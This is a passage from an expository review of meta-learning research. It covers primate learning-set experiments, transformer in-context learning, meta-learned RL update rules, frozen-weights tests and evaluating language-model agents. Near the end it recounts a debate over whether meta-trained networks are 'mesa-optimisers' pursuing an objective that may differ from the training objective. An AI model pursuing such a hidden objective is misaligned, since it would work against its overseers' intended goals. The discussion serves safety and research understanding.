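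Other experiments set limits on each theory. Monkeys can learn to leave an object that has just brought a reward, or to stay with one that has not, so a reward acts as a signal and doesn't automatically strengthen the choice before it. When experimenters taught each of these patterns separately, win-stay (staying with a rewarded object) was the hardest to learn. This counts against the view that monkeys take naturally to the full win-stay, lose-shift rule.

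An animal with a general win-stay, lose-shift rule should also do well immediately on *reversal* problems, in which the food moves to the other object partway through, because one loss would be enough to make it switch. Training on object problems helped monkeys with reversals, but the transfer was far from complete. Chimpanzees showed better transfer in the opposite direction. After repeated reversals with just a few objects, they solved new object problems efficiently from the second trial, which is good evidence that they were using something like the rule.

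An experiment by Lockhart and colleagues suggests that the monkeys' knowledge was narrower. After the first trial, the researchers replaced one of the objects with a new one. On the second trial, the monkeys were right 85% of the time if the object they had first chosen was still there, but scored at chance if it had been replaced. A monkey that reasoned "this one was empty, so the food is under the other" would have picked the remaining object after a loss. These monkeys had apparently learned only about the object they had touched, although later work found some learning about the other object after long practice.

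The dispute is partly about definitions. Expecting objects to matter and sides not to is knowledge about a family of problems, so on Medin's account the monkeys meet the broad definition of learning to learn but not the narrow one. Ortega and colleagues would call the same expectation a prior.

### Two thousand trials on six problems

The amount of practice does not explain the monkeys' improvement. Medin reports that after 2,000 trials on only six problems, Riopelle's monkeys did about as well on a series of new problems as monkeys with no earlier training. Similarly, after 840 trials on two problems, Treichler's monkeys did not immediately use win-stay, lose-shift on new objects.

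Yet in another of Riopelle's experiments, five monkeys performed excellently on new objects straight away after training on just four objects. They had first learned ten preliminary problems. The training then used every possible pairing of the four objects, with each member of a pair correct in turn, which made 12 combinations. The monkeys met each combination 18 times, for 216 problems in all.

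A likely reason for the difference is that the monkeys could solve only the fixed problems from memory. Each of the six fixed problems came up for more than 300 trials and its answer never changed, so a monkey could remember the six correct objects. Each of the four objects was wrong as often as it was right, so remembering an earlier answer didn't help, and the monkey had to find out again each time which object was correct.

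This can't be the whole explanation, because Riopelle and Moon found a further benefit from variety. They gave three groups of monkeys ten problems a day. One group got only new problems, while the other two got seven old ones and three new ones. The answers to the old problems stayed the same for one of these two groups and were randomly reassigned for the other. When all three groups were later tested on new objects, the group that had trained only on new problems did better than both others. Each group had only four monkeys, so the result is tentative, but it suggests that changing the answers doesn't provide the full benefit of changing the objects.

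Variety without useful feedback can even slow later learning. Rumbaugh and colleagues gave squirrel monkeys 3,000 trials in which they were rewarded half the time, whichever object they chose. Afterwards, the monkeys improved more slowly on ordinary problems, even when the earlier trials had included 500 different objects.

### Rats and the odd one out

Some problems can be solved either on the first try or through feedback, so experimenters can test which way an animal solves them. *Learning set formation and conceptualization* (Thomas, 2012) describes experiments with *oddity* problems, in which two objects match, a third differs, and the food is always with the odd one. An animal that has learned this rule can choose correctly from any new set before receiving feedback.

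Thomas and his colleagues gave rats sets of objects in which one smelled different from the others. They repeated each set for five trials, changing the position of the odd object. In the largest study, all four rats stayed at chance on the first trial, even after many problems. On the second trial, they averaged 76% over 60 problems. If a guess among three objects succeeds a third of the time, a rat would score 76% by using the first result on about 64% of problems and guessing on the rest. The rats had become good at using feedback, but they hadn't learned that the odd object was always correct, which would have let them choose it without feedback.

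Thomas takes this as evidence that an animal can do well on Harlow's problems without forming a concept. He also doubts that it needs a rule. It could associate one object with food and remember this for the next few trials, and long practice could make it do this more efficiently. He accepts that others may count win-stay, lose-shift as a kind of concept, and thinks no experiment is likely to settle whether an animal follows such a rule.

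The rat results also show that a test can underestimate an animal's ability to learn. With objects that differed mainly in appearance, rats were only about 55% correct on the second trial after 1,000 problems, while chimpanzees reached 90% or more after about 200. Rats are colour-blind and see poorly. When the objects smelled different, their results were comparable to those of chimpanzees, which suggests that early comparisons between species had partly measured eyesight.

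### How new the test task is

"New task" can mean several things, and success means something different in each case.

| Test task | Example | What success supports |
|---|---|---|
| The same task with a new random seed | The same two objects, with the sides drawn afresh | The agent has retained what it learned, and retrieval is enough to explain it |
| A new member of the family | Two objects it has never seen | The agent uses feedback well within this family, provided its first attempt is at chance |
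| A new family | Shape problems after colour problems | Its way of learning does not depend on details peculiar to the training family |
| A rule that contradicts training | The food moves after every win | The agent can abandon an assumption when its results contradict it |

The boundaries between degrees of novelty depend on how the experimenter describes the tasks. For an agent that has raced on asphalt and gravel, racing on ice is a new task from the same family, but whether a boat race counts as a new family depends on what the races share. Experimenters should therefore say what the test task shares with the training tasks, and report results for each degree of novelty separately. *METTA*, for instance, reports one set of scores for new versions of familiar robot-arm tasks and another for kinds of task absent from training.

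An agent's results can fall between the second and third rows. After 168 colour problems, Takemura's three monkeys at first performed at chance on the second trial of shape problems, so their skill did not carry over directly. But they became efficient at shape problems sooner than they had at colour problems. A test of only the first few shape problems would not have shown this faster learning.

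When a rule contradicts training, the first attempt may fall below chance, and the speed of recovery matters more. Riopelle gave monkeys six problems a day and made the last one a repeat of an earlier problem with the answer swapped. Early on, they chose wrongly on 80% of first trials on these repeats because they remembered the old answer. By the end of 63 days, this had fallen to 60%, and on the remaining trials they did as well as on ordinary problems. The first-trial errors don't show poor learning, since only a good memory could produce them. An agent that fails when the rule changes may still have learned how to learn the original family of problems.

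Machines succeed much more often on new tasks from the family they were trained on than on tasks outside it. Kirsch (2025), in *Automating AI Research*, notes that most meta-learning research has tested models on problems similar to their training tasks. Such models can learn these problems very quickly, but adapt poorly to substantially different ones. Standard human-designed learning algorithms are slower but work on almost anything.

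### From memorised answers to general learning

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) studied what moves a network from one row of the table to the next. They generated many tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled every image with one random transformation and shuffled the ten labels, so a 3 might be labelled 7. The network, a transformer, reads a series of labelled images and predicts the label of the next image. Because the labels are newly shuffled, it can't know the first one and should get it right one time in ten. Its weights stay fixed during the test, so any improvement comes from the labelled examples.

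The researchers trained separate networks on different numbers of tasks and measured how much each improved between its first prediction and its last. The networks fell into three groups.

| Number of training tasks | Familiar task | New task, same images | New task, different images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Right from the start, so no improvement | No improvement | No improvement |
| Medium | Improves | No improvement | No improvement |
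| Large | Improves | Improves | Improves |

Networks trained on a medium number of tasks are the most likely to be mistaken for general learners. Their accuracy on a familiar task rises as examples arrive because the examples help them recognise which stored task they are facing, much as the light helped agent C. General learning would produce the same rise, so only the unfamiliar tasks distinguish the two. In these experiments, general learning required at least 8,192 training tasks.

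A network trained only on scrambled digits could also learn from other kinds of picture. After 99 labelled examples, its accuracy was 74% on new digit tasks, 62% on pictures of clothing and 53% on Japanese characters. On two collections of colour photographs it was only 19% and 15%, not far above guessing. Ordinary gradient descent did no better on the photographs with 100 examples, so the low scores may reflect the difficulty of the tasks as much as the narrowness of the network's learning ability. Accuracy on one of the two collections rose to about 45% when the network was given features from another network already trained on photographs. Prior knowledge can therefore help a general learning procedure.

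Memory mattered as much as the number of tasks. A learner that doesn't change its weights has to store everything it finds out in its running memory. Kirsch and colleagues compared several kinds of network and found that the size of this memory was a much better predictor of how well they learned than the number of weights. The LSTM, an older recurrent design, reached only 25% on new digit tasks. An agent that fails such a test may simply have too little memory to retain what it learns from feedback.

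The result also depends on when in training the network is tested. Networks trained on many tasks often made almost no progress for about 35,000 training steps and then improved suddenly, so an early test would have found no general learning. General learning may also weaken later in training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes networks that kept moving closer to a memorising solution, even when they trained on enough varied tasks to sustain general learning through all 100,000 steps. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes that above some critical number of tasks, a network never switches to memorising. Both could be right if the critical number is higher than the numbers of tasks used in the 2025 experiments.

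As with Riopelle's monkeys, memory is enough when the tasks are few and their answers never change. But the network receives the correct label after every image, whatever it predicted. An agent in reinforcement learning also has to choose actions that produce informative feedback.

### The alchemist that ignored its results

Wang, King and colleagues (2021) built a video game, *Alchemy*, to test that ability. The player dips stones into coloured potions, which change the stones' size, shape, colour and value, and then drops them into a cauldron to score points. A game has ten rounds, each with three stones and twelve potions. The potions' effects stay the same within a game but change between games, with 167,424 possible "chemistries". Some principles hold in every game. For instance, red and green potions always have opposite effects, so a player who has tried one knows what the other will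 do.

The researchers trained two strong agents on millions of games, then fixed their weights and tested them on 1,000 new games. The agents scored 140 and 156. These scores are hard to interpret alone, so the researchers wrote three reference players for comparison. The first dips stones into random potions until the stones reach the highest value. The second, the *ideal observer*, keeps track of every chemistry that fits the results so far and plans the best moves for the current round. The third knows the chemistry from the start.

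| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random dipping | 145.7 |
| First trained agent (IMPALA) | 140.2 |
| Second trained agent (VMPO) | 156.2 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| Player who knows the chemistry | 288.5 |

The better agent's score was less than 8% of the way from random dipping's score to the ideal observer's. Random dipping scores well because each stone displays its current value, so a player can stop at the right moment without remembering anything about the potions. A player that presses buttons at random would have been far too easy to beat, so the appropriate baseline is the best simple strategy that doesn't use information from earlier attempts.

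The agent's behaviour was consistent with its score. The ideal observer used fewer potions in the last round than in the first, because by then it knew what they did, but the agent used as many in the last round as in the first. The ideal observer could have worked out the chemistry from the results of the agent's experiments, but the agent did not act on those results. A model that ignores the opposite pairs also fitted the agent's choices better than one that uses them.

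To find the cause, Wang, King and colleagues removed the graphics and movement from the game. This made no difference, so the problem was neither poor vision nor clumsy control. When they told the agent the chemistry in this simplified version, its score rose almost to the level of the ideal observer. The agent could evidently use the knowledge but had not learned to acquire it. The most promising remedy was to have the agent predict the chemistry, and features of the stones and potions, during training. In the simplified version, it then came close to the ideal observer without being given extra information during the test. *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also reports large improvements in the simplified version, from an agent that plans ahead with a learned model of the game.

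### A learning rule tested on fresh agents

In all these experiments, the tested agent had also done the training, so it brought both its knowledge and its way of learning to the test. Another approach separates the two by training a learning rule and then giving it to agents with no prior knowledge.

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, summarise a system of this kind that they published in *Nature*. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm contains equations, written by people, that say how an agent's weights should change after each experience. Here a second neural network, the *meta-network*, takes the place of those equations. The procedure runs as follows:

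1. Start a large population of agents, each in its own game, and give the meta-network random weights.
2. Let the agents play. Each one outputs its policy along with some extra predictions that have no set meaning.
3. The meta-network reads the agent's actions, rewards and predictions and produces targets for its outputs. The agent's weights then move towards those targets.
4. Measure how well the updated agents play, and calculate how the meta-network would have to change for them to play better.
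5. Adjust the meta-network accordingly and repeat, replacing old agents with fresh ones from time to time.

After this training, the meta-network is fixed. The researchers trained one version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and then used it to train new agents on two sets of games that were not in its training. They trained another, Disco103, on all three sets, 103 games in total. They tested both versions on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which differ from the training games in what the agent sees and what it can do. On several benchmarks, agents trained with these rules matched or outperformed agents trained with the best human-designed rules. Training on more games, and more varied ones, produced better rules.

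An agent in these tests starts with random weights, so it has no stored answers, features or habits from earlier games. Before its first update, it plays no better than an agent with any other learning rule. Because the tests rule out a head start by design, its whole lead comes from how its rule uses feedback to change the weights. This is the clearest evidence so far for the narrow claim that earlier tasks have improved the learning procedure itself.

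However, the claim is true of the rule, not of any agent that uses it. An agent trained with Disco103 can master Sokoban, but nothing in the experiment indicates that this makes it a better learner. The rule may also contain general assumptions about games, such as how far ahead it is useful to look. Oh and colleagues found that the extra predictions had come to carry information about upcoming large rewards and changes in the agent's behaviour. People still chose the overall design, in which the agent makes predictions and the rule sets targets for them.

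In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues had already searched for a complete update rule, training it on simple tasks such as grid worlds before applying it to Atari. Researchers have seldom compared ways of finding such rules, as Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, so it is still unclear which works best. *DiscoGen* (2026) partly addresses this by generating problems in which newly discovered algorithms are evaluated on hidden test tasks.

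Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, repeated the procedure on a far smaller scale and included a control that isolates the effect of the training. He trained a rule on sixteen games generated by random neural networks, then compared new agents that learned with the trained rule to new agents that learned with the same rule before training. He also tested Disco103 and the human-designed DQN. The table gives average scores (higher is better) over five agents after four million steps of practice on human-designed games.

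| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.42 | 3.48 | 1.55 | 9.18 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN beat the untrained rule on all six games in the table, so training on artificial games had made it a better learning rule. The size of the improvement depended on how new the games were. On four generated games it had not trained on, it covered 96% of the distance between random play and DQN. On the six in the table, it covered between 19% and 65% of the distance between the untrained rule and DQN. It was also unreliable. In Space Invaders, three agents scored between 271 and 284, while the other two scored 19 and 34, worse than under the untrained rule. GREMLIN was trained only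 once, so another training run might produce a better or worse rule.

Disco103 beat DQN only on Qbert and Seaquest. Both belong to the standard Atari set that Disco103 trained on, though here the agents read the game's memory instead of the screen. DQN was ahead on Acrobot and LunarLander, which were not in that set. These results are a reason not to call Disco103 better in general, but the comparison was not a fair test of it, because Gaspard used small networks and short practice. The original researchers designed the rule with larger agents that read images and practiced for up to 200 million steps.

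Disco103 has also been tested with a partner that is learning too, a situation its training never included. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) trained agents on cooperative tasks, then swapped partners to see which agent was responsible for the progress. In a short navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.07 points over training. But when the trained Disco103 agent was paired with its partner as it had been at the start, the score was 0.12 points lower than before training. The team's rising curve therefore did not show that the agent itself had improved.

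## Checking for learning while the weights are fixed

A learning rule like Disco103 works by changing an agent's weights. A network with a memory can also improve at a new task without changing its weights, because its internal activity changes with every attempt. If the score still rises after an experimenter fixes the weights, the improvement must come from what the network has kept from earlier attempts. Passing this *frozen-weights test* is the usual evidence that such a network has learned to learn, but other checks are also needed.

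### Learning in activity

In a recurrent network, some of the numbers computed at one moment feed back in at the next. These numbers are the network's *activity*, and they serve as its memory. Mikulik and colleagues describe the network as two functions of its latest input x and its previous memory s:

output = f(x, s)

new memory = g(x, s)

The weights determine f and g, so both functions stay the same when the weights are fixed. The output can still change from one attempt to the next because s changes.

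Wang and colleagues train and test such a network in these steps:

1. Draw a new task and clear the memory.
2. At every step, give the network the current observation, its own last action and the reward that followed. A gambling machine offers nothing to look at, so there the network gets the number of the pull instead.
3. Let the network update its memory and choose an action. The memory carries over from one attempt to the next until the task ends.
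4. Use an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm to adjust the weights slightly, so that the network collects more reward over whole tasks.
5. Repeat this for thousands of tasks, then leave out step 4 and test the network on new ones.

An ordinary agent's reward affects only its training. Here the reward is also an input, so the network can respond to it straight away. No fixed choice of lever does well on every machine, so step 4 favours weights that make later choices depend on earlier results.

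Duan and colleagues developed a similar method, RL², in 2016. Their network also keeps its memory between episodes of the same task, so what it finds on one run through a maze can help on the next.

An agent's average payout can rise while its rules stay fixed, even if its only memory is a single number. In this example, one of two levers pays 75% of the time and the other 25%. The agent keeps a number m, which starts at 0. It goes up by 1 whenever lever 1 pays or lever 2 fails, and down by 1 whenever lever 1 fails or lever 2 pays. The agent pulls lever 1 if m is positive, lever 2 if m is negative, and either one at random if m is 0. Each result favours one lever by odds of three to one, so the probability that lever 1 is better is 3^m/(1 + 3^m), which is 75% at m = 1 and 90% at m = 2. The average payout rises from 0.50 on the first pull to 0.63 on the second and 0.70 on the sixth, and it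 eventually approaches 0.75.

### Planning and Harlow's problem

Neuroscientists use a *two-step task* to distinguish *model-free* learners, which repeat actions that led to reward, from *model-based* learners, which work out where each action is likely to lead. In Wang and colleagues' version, action 1 leads to state A 75% of the time and to state B otherwise, while action 2 does the reverse. One state gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, with these probabilities assigned at random for each new task.

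The two kinds of learner differ most clearly after an unlikely transition. If a model-free learner chooses action 2, lands in A anyway and wins, it tends to choose action 2 again. A model-based learner switches to action 1, because A is probably the good state and action 1 usually leads there. If A is the good state, action 1 wins 70% of the time and action 2 only 30%.

With its weights fixed, the trained network showed the model-based pattern, although it had been trained with a model-free algorithm. The procedure in its activity therefore differed from the one that had set its weights. Wang and colleagues caution that the pattern could be interpreted in other ways. The transition probabilities were the same in every task, so the weights could contain a rule such as "after a win in A, choose action 1". A network with that rule would still have to learn which state gave the reward, but it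 would not have to plan.

They also built a version of Harlow's object problem on a simulated screen. The network had to centre its view on a cross and then turn towards one of two photographs, with a reward of 1 for the right one and a penalty of 1 for the wrong one. The same photograph stayed correct for up to ten trials, but the side it appeared on varied. They trained the network on 1,000 photographs and tested it on 1,000 others. The successful networks always chose correctly from the second trial on, which shows that this training can produce a one-trial learner. Even with the best settings, it did so in only 43% of training runs for a network with two memory layers and 26% for one with a single layer.

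*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), by Jane Wang and other researchers at the AI company DeepMind, proposed that the brain works in a similar way. In this proposal, dopamine signals slowly train the connections of the prefrontal cortex, whose activity then learns quickly by itself. Like the networks, people use a larger step size when payouts change fast. This match in behaviour makes the proposal plausible but does not establish that the brain and the network work alike.

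### Clearing the memory and disconnecting the reward

The one-number agent illustrates the results to expect from further checks. The table gives its average payout when an experimenter interferes with its memory or with the reward signal it receives, while the machine still pays out as usual.

| Condition | Pull 1 | Pull 2 | Pull 4 | Pull 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
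| Memory cleared before every pull | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reward signal replaced by a coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wins shown as losses, and losses as wins | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Clearing the memory between tasks is normal procedure and stops the last machine's answer from influencing the next game. Clearing it in the middle of a task tests whether the memory holds what the agent has found out. If it does, the score should drop to its first-attempt level and then climb again. If the score stays high, the agent must be getting the answer from something else, such as the current observation. A transformer usually reads the record of earlier attempts instead of keeping a running memory, so deleting that record is the equivalent check.

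When Wang and colleagues removed only the reward input, performance was at chance on all the lever games and on the two-step task. This shows that the other inputs did not reveal the answer. Removing an input from an already trained network, though, can disrupt it simply because it has never run without that input. Sham feedback, such as the reward signals from another game, avoids this problem because every signal still looks normal. Reversing wins and losses is even more informative. An agent that uses its rewards should then do worse than chance, whereas a network that is merely disrupted would usually fall only to chance.

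Finding the right information in a network's memory is weaker evidence than any of these checks. Mikulik and colleagues compared their networks' memories with those of an ideal learner, and on the lever games even untrained networks' memories often looked similar to the ideal learner's. They suspect that a large random network turns almost every history into a distinct pattern of activity. Another program could then read the history from that pattern, even though the untrained network makes no sensible use of it. An experimenter who examines a trained network's memory therefore needs to compare it with an untrained network's, and to check that the trained network's choices depend on what its memory holds.

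### Comparison with the best possible learner

An agent can pass all these checks and still learn badly. For instance, the rule win-stay, lose-shift uses reward and a memory of the last pull. On the machine with payouts of 75% and 25%, it earns 0.63 on the second pull and never improves on that, because it forgets everything except the latest result. The one-number agent earns the same on the second and third pulls and does better from the fourth, so a test that ended after three pulls would not distinguish them.

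For some games, an experimenter can calculate the best possible strategy. When two levers pay independently, that strategy is to pull the lever with the higher *Gittins index*, which combines the lever's record so far with the value of learning more about it. Wang and colleagues compared their network with this strategy and two general-purpose ones. *Thompson sampling* draws a plausible payout for each lever, based on results so far, and pulls the lever with the highest draw. *UCB* (upper confidence bound) favours levers it has tried less often. On the family of machines it had trained on, the network lost less reward than Thompson sampling or UCB, but more than the Gittins strategy.

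Mikulik and colleagues tested whether their near-ideal networks also worked like ideal learners internally. They trained one translator to convert a network's memory into the ideal learner's and another to do the reverse, then checked whether each translated memory produced the right outputs. Translating from the network to the ideal learner worked well, but translating in the other direction often did not.

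This probably happened because the networks kept needless detail. To forecast a coin of unknown bias, a learner needs only the numbers of heads and tails so far. An ideal learner should therefore have the same memory after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but a network may have two different ones. After 20 tosses there are only 21 possible counts of heads, but more than a million possible sequences. Training doesn't penalise the extra detail as long as the forecasts are right.

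Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, tested whether a more compact memory helps. They split the agent into two networks. One compresses the history into a short summary and learns only by predicting the next observation and reward. The other uses that summary to choose actions and learns from reward. On the ordinary two-lever game, this agent and an RL² agent both played almost ideally, but the new agent's summaries came closer to an ideal learner's beliefs.

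The difference in memory mattered more when an agent had to look for information. In one task, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a treasure behind the other. Opening the wrong door loses 100 points, opening the right one earns 10, and listening for a noisy clue loses 1. If a clue is right 85% of the time, opening a door after one clue loses 6.5 points on average, but opening it after two clues that agree gains 6.7. Another task was the game where a poor eleventh lever reveals the best one. On the hardest tasks of this sort, only the agent with the predictive network learned the best strategy.

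Wang and colleagues' network had mastered the eleven-lever game without such help, but it received each payout as a separate signal, while Kuo and colleagues' agents received a plain number. As in *Alchemy*, an agent whose design would allow it to learn may still fail to use feedback because its training did too little to help it form a useful memory.

### The order in which an agent learns

Two agents can reach the same score by learning different parts of a task first. In *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, Rabinowitz (2019) compared ordinary networks, which learned a single problem through training, with meta-trained networks, which learned the same kind of problem while their weights were fixed. He used three problems that earlier researchers had found ordinary networks learn in stages.

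In one task, the network had to learn how several inputs combine linearly to produce several outputs. Such a relationship consists of independent components, some strong and some weak, and ordinary training learns the strong ones first. In another, the network had to learn a curve made of five waves, and ordinary training learned the slow waves before the fast ones. In the third, the agent faced five situations, each with its own best action. The best action was rewarded 80% of the time and the others 20% of the time.

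| What the network has to learn | Ordinary training | Meta-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| A component 50 times weaker than another | About 9 times as long | 1.05 times as long |
| The fastest wave, compared with the slowest | 6.4 times as long | 1.5 times as long |
| The last situation learned, compared with the first | About 400 times as long | 4.3 times as long |

The delay in the third problem arises because success in one situation makes the ordinary agent more likely to choose the same action in the others, where that action is wrong, so it explores less there. Using a separate network for each situation reduced the delay from a factor of 400 to a factor of about 2. The meta-trained networks showed almost none of this interference. Their delay was a factor of 4.3 with one network for all five situations and 3.9 with separate networks.

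These results help distinguish faster learning from a different way of learning. The meta-trained network learned the linear problem from roughly a thousandth as much data as ordinary training needed. A faster version of ordinary training would still have learned the strong components first, which the meta-trained network did not. Switching to another standard training algorithm changed the speed of ordinary learning but kept the strong-first order. The type of network did not explain the difference either, because the same recurrent network also learned in stages when trained on one problem. On the two curve-fitting problems, calculated ideal learners learned all the parts together, much as the meta-trained networks did.

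How well the meta-trained networks learned depended on the range of problems they had trained on. They did not fully learn components much stronger than those in training, and networks trained only on the three fastest waves did not learn the other waves at all. The order of learning also depended on the amount of meta-training. Early in meta-training, for example, a network could learn the slow waves of a new curve but not the fast ones. Rabinowitz expects that strong priors or a limited memory could also bring back learning in stages, so such stages do not prove that an agent has failed to learn how to learn.

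### When the best strategy is not to learn

Meta-training can also produce an agent that ignores its results because doing so earns more reward. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) worked out when this happens in a game with two levers. One lever always gives a reward of 0. The other gives an average reward of μ, which is fixed during a game but varies between games with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of σ_p. Individual rewards from this lever vary around μ with a standard deviation of σ_l. A game lasts T pulls, which they call the agent's lifetime.

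An agent can try the uncertain lever n times and then stay with whichever lever looks better. Its expected total is

−n + (T − n) × (average of μ, counted as 0 in games where the lever looks worse than 0)

The first term is the payout the agent loses by exploring, and the second is what it gains by using the result. If σ_p and σ_l are both 1, two trial pulls lose 2 on average and gain about 0.044 for each remaining pull. Over a lifetime of 100 pulls, the gain is about 4.3, which exceeds the loss. Over ten pulls it is 0.35, so the agent does better if it never pulls the uncertain lever. If individual payouts vary ten times as much, exploring is not worthwhile even over 100 pulls.

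The researchers trained recurrent networks like Wang and colleagues' under many combinations of σ_p, σ_l and lifetime. The results matched the theory. Under some combinations, the networks tried the uncertain lever and learned from it. Under others, they always chose the safe lever, even in games where the uncertain one was better, and the boundary between the two behaviours was sharp. The researchers also examined the activity of one network of each kind. The learning network's activity settled into one of two patterns, depending on which lever was better, while the non-learning network's activity settled into a single pattern.

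Near the boundary, chance mattered a lot. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks with different random seeds under conditions where learning was slightly better. Some never explored, while others explored and learned, so the overall average would describe neither group.

The same effect of lifetime appeared in a small maze with three rewards. The smallest reward was always in the same place, while the two larger ones moved between tasks. Networks trained with short lifetimes went straight to the smallest reward every time. Those trained with longer lifetimes searched for the larger rewards, remembered where they were and took a shorter route on later trips. Towards the end of a lifetime, when there was too little time to reach a distant reward, they went to a nearer one instead.

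A flat within-task curve can therefore come from training that worked perfectly. On a familiar kind of task, such an agent scores well on its first attempt and doesn't improve afterwards, because it has learned that the task ends too soon for feedback to help. Giving it more time in the test is not enough to make it start learning. In 100-step tests, networks trained for short lifetimes did worse than networks trained for longer lifetimes. An experimenter should test at the length used in training and treat performance in longer tests as a separate question.

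### The dispute over what had emerged

Adam Scholl's 2020 LessWrong post on Botvinick's research started an argument about how much the frozen-weights result shows. Scholl reported that DeepMind researchers had seen a learning algorithm arise spontaneously. According to Botvinick, this needed only a system with memory, trained by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks. Scholl took it as tentative evidence that training readily produces *mesa-optimisers*, trained systems that run their own optimisation process to pursue an objective. AI safety researchers worry that this objective might differ from the one used in training.

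Rohin Shah replied that basic theory already predicts a policy that depends on past observations, and here the reward is one of those observations. He compared the network to a Pong-playing program that looks at where the ball is before moving. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) similarly treats these networks as agents that learn to act optimally in an environment they can only partly observe.

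The two sides agreed on more than the tone of the argument suggests. Shah was willing to call the result a learning algorithm, and he accepted that the learning happens in the network's activity. He objected to treating the result as important new evidence, and thought it revealed almost nothing about whether the weights contain a search procedure. When Scholl pointed out that experienced researchers had found the result noteworthy, Shah conceded that this counted against his claim that it should have been obvious to them. Scholl added a note to the post saying that Shah and another safety researcher, Evan Hubinger, disagreed with his reading.

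One of the other participants suggested that a simple rule could be enough, such as usually choosing the image that had recently brought the most reward. Another answered that the networks track the statistics an ideal learner would need. The evidence supports the second view for the lever games, where the networks perform almost as well as an ideal learner and their memories largely correspond to its memory. In Harlow's problem, the simple rule "win-stay, lose-shift" is a perfect strategy, so a perfect score cannot show that a network does anything more complicated. Neither result shows that a network searches through possible plans, so Shah's caution about mesa-optimisation was justified, even though Scholl was right that the networks learn with their weights fixed.

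Later studies have examined the internal workings of such agents more directly. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a transformer on planning tasks inspired by rodent experiments and found that its strategy fitted neither the standard model-free nor the standard model-based description. The transformer stored intermediate results in its memory of earlier experience and used them when it chose. Model-free and model-based, the two labels used for the two-step task, may therefore not cover all the ways a network can choose.

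*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) uses mathematical proof to study whether a transformer can carry out standard reinforcement-learning algorithms in its activity, including the steps that evaluate and improve the policy. Such a proof shows what a network could do with suitable weights, but finding out which procedure a particular trained network uses still requires examining that network.

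### What the frozen-weights test can miss

An agent with stored answers, such as agent C in the lever game, can pass the frozen-weights test, because it can follow the coloured light without changing its weights. Disconnecting the reward shows that C isn't using the reward to learn, since it can still find the right lever.

Some stored answers are harder to detect because the agent needs feedback to choose among them. For example, an agent might have memorised 100 gambling machines and use its first few results to recognise which one it is playing. Its score would rise while its weights are fixed, drop when someone clears its memory, and fall to chance when the reward signal is random. On those 100 machines it may match the best possible learner, because recognising the machine is the best strategy when there are no other machines. Only a test on new machines can show whether it can do more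 than recognise the ones it has memorised. Kirsch and colleagues' networks with a medium number of training tasks behaved in much the same way as this agent.

The same kind of network can use different mechanisms for recognition and for more general learning. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* examines transformers trained on sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. Some networks recognised the sequences they had trained on, while others could handle new ones. Within each group, some used only how often each symbol appeared, and others also used which symbols followed which. All four kinds adapted to their input with fixed weights, but they used different circuits.

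The test gives the wrong answer for agents that learn by changing their weights. MAML adapts to a new task through gradient updates, so fixing its weights stops the learning the experimenter wants to measure. The same is true of a fresh agent trained with Disco103. The experimenter should instead fix whatever the earlier tasks shaped, such as the starting weights or the update rule, and let the agent's weights change on the new task. If an agent learns both with and without weight changes, testing it under both conditions shows how much of its improvement depends on those changes.

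Researchers cannot hold the connections in a person's or a monkey's brain fixed during an experiment. Harlow's monkeys chose the right object after a single trial, but we cannot tell from their behaviour alone whether they stored the result of that trial in ongoing neural activity, in rapidly changed connections, or in both.

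## Judging language-model agents whose training history is unknown

A *large language model* is a network trained first to continue text from a vast collection of documents, and usually then to do tasks such as answering questions and writing programs. It becomes an agent when software describes a game to it and carries out its replies. The agent's score often rises from one attempt to the next, but an outsider who wants to know why has no matched comparison agent like those in the earlier experiments, because nobody outside the company can train the same network without the earlier tasks. Unlike the earlier experimenters, the outsider also can't be certain that any public task is new to the model, because companies rarely list everything they trained it on.

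The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of puzzle tests for AI, tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on puzzles made of coloured grids, which the model received as numbers. The prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching the test's colour code. The foundation's report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats this as strong evidence that the training data contained many of these puzzles. The model need not have seen the answers to the test puzzles, but its score alone would not have revealed its familiarity with the format.

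### Where the improvement is kept

A language-model agent can keep what it gains from experience in three places. The first is its *context*, the text it reads before each reply, which may include a record of earlier attempts. The second is an outside memory, such as files of notes or programs that it writes and consults later. The third is its weights, if someone trains the model further between attempts. In the foundation's 2024 competition, for instance, programs that trained on the test puzzles as they met them scored 53.5% on its first set of private puzzles.

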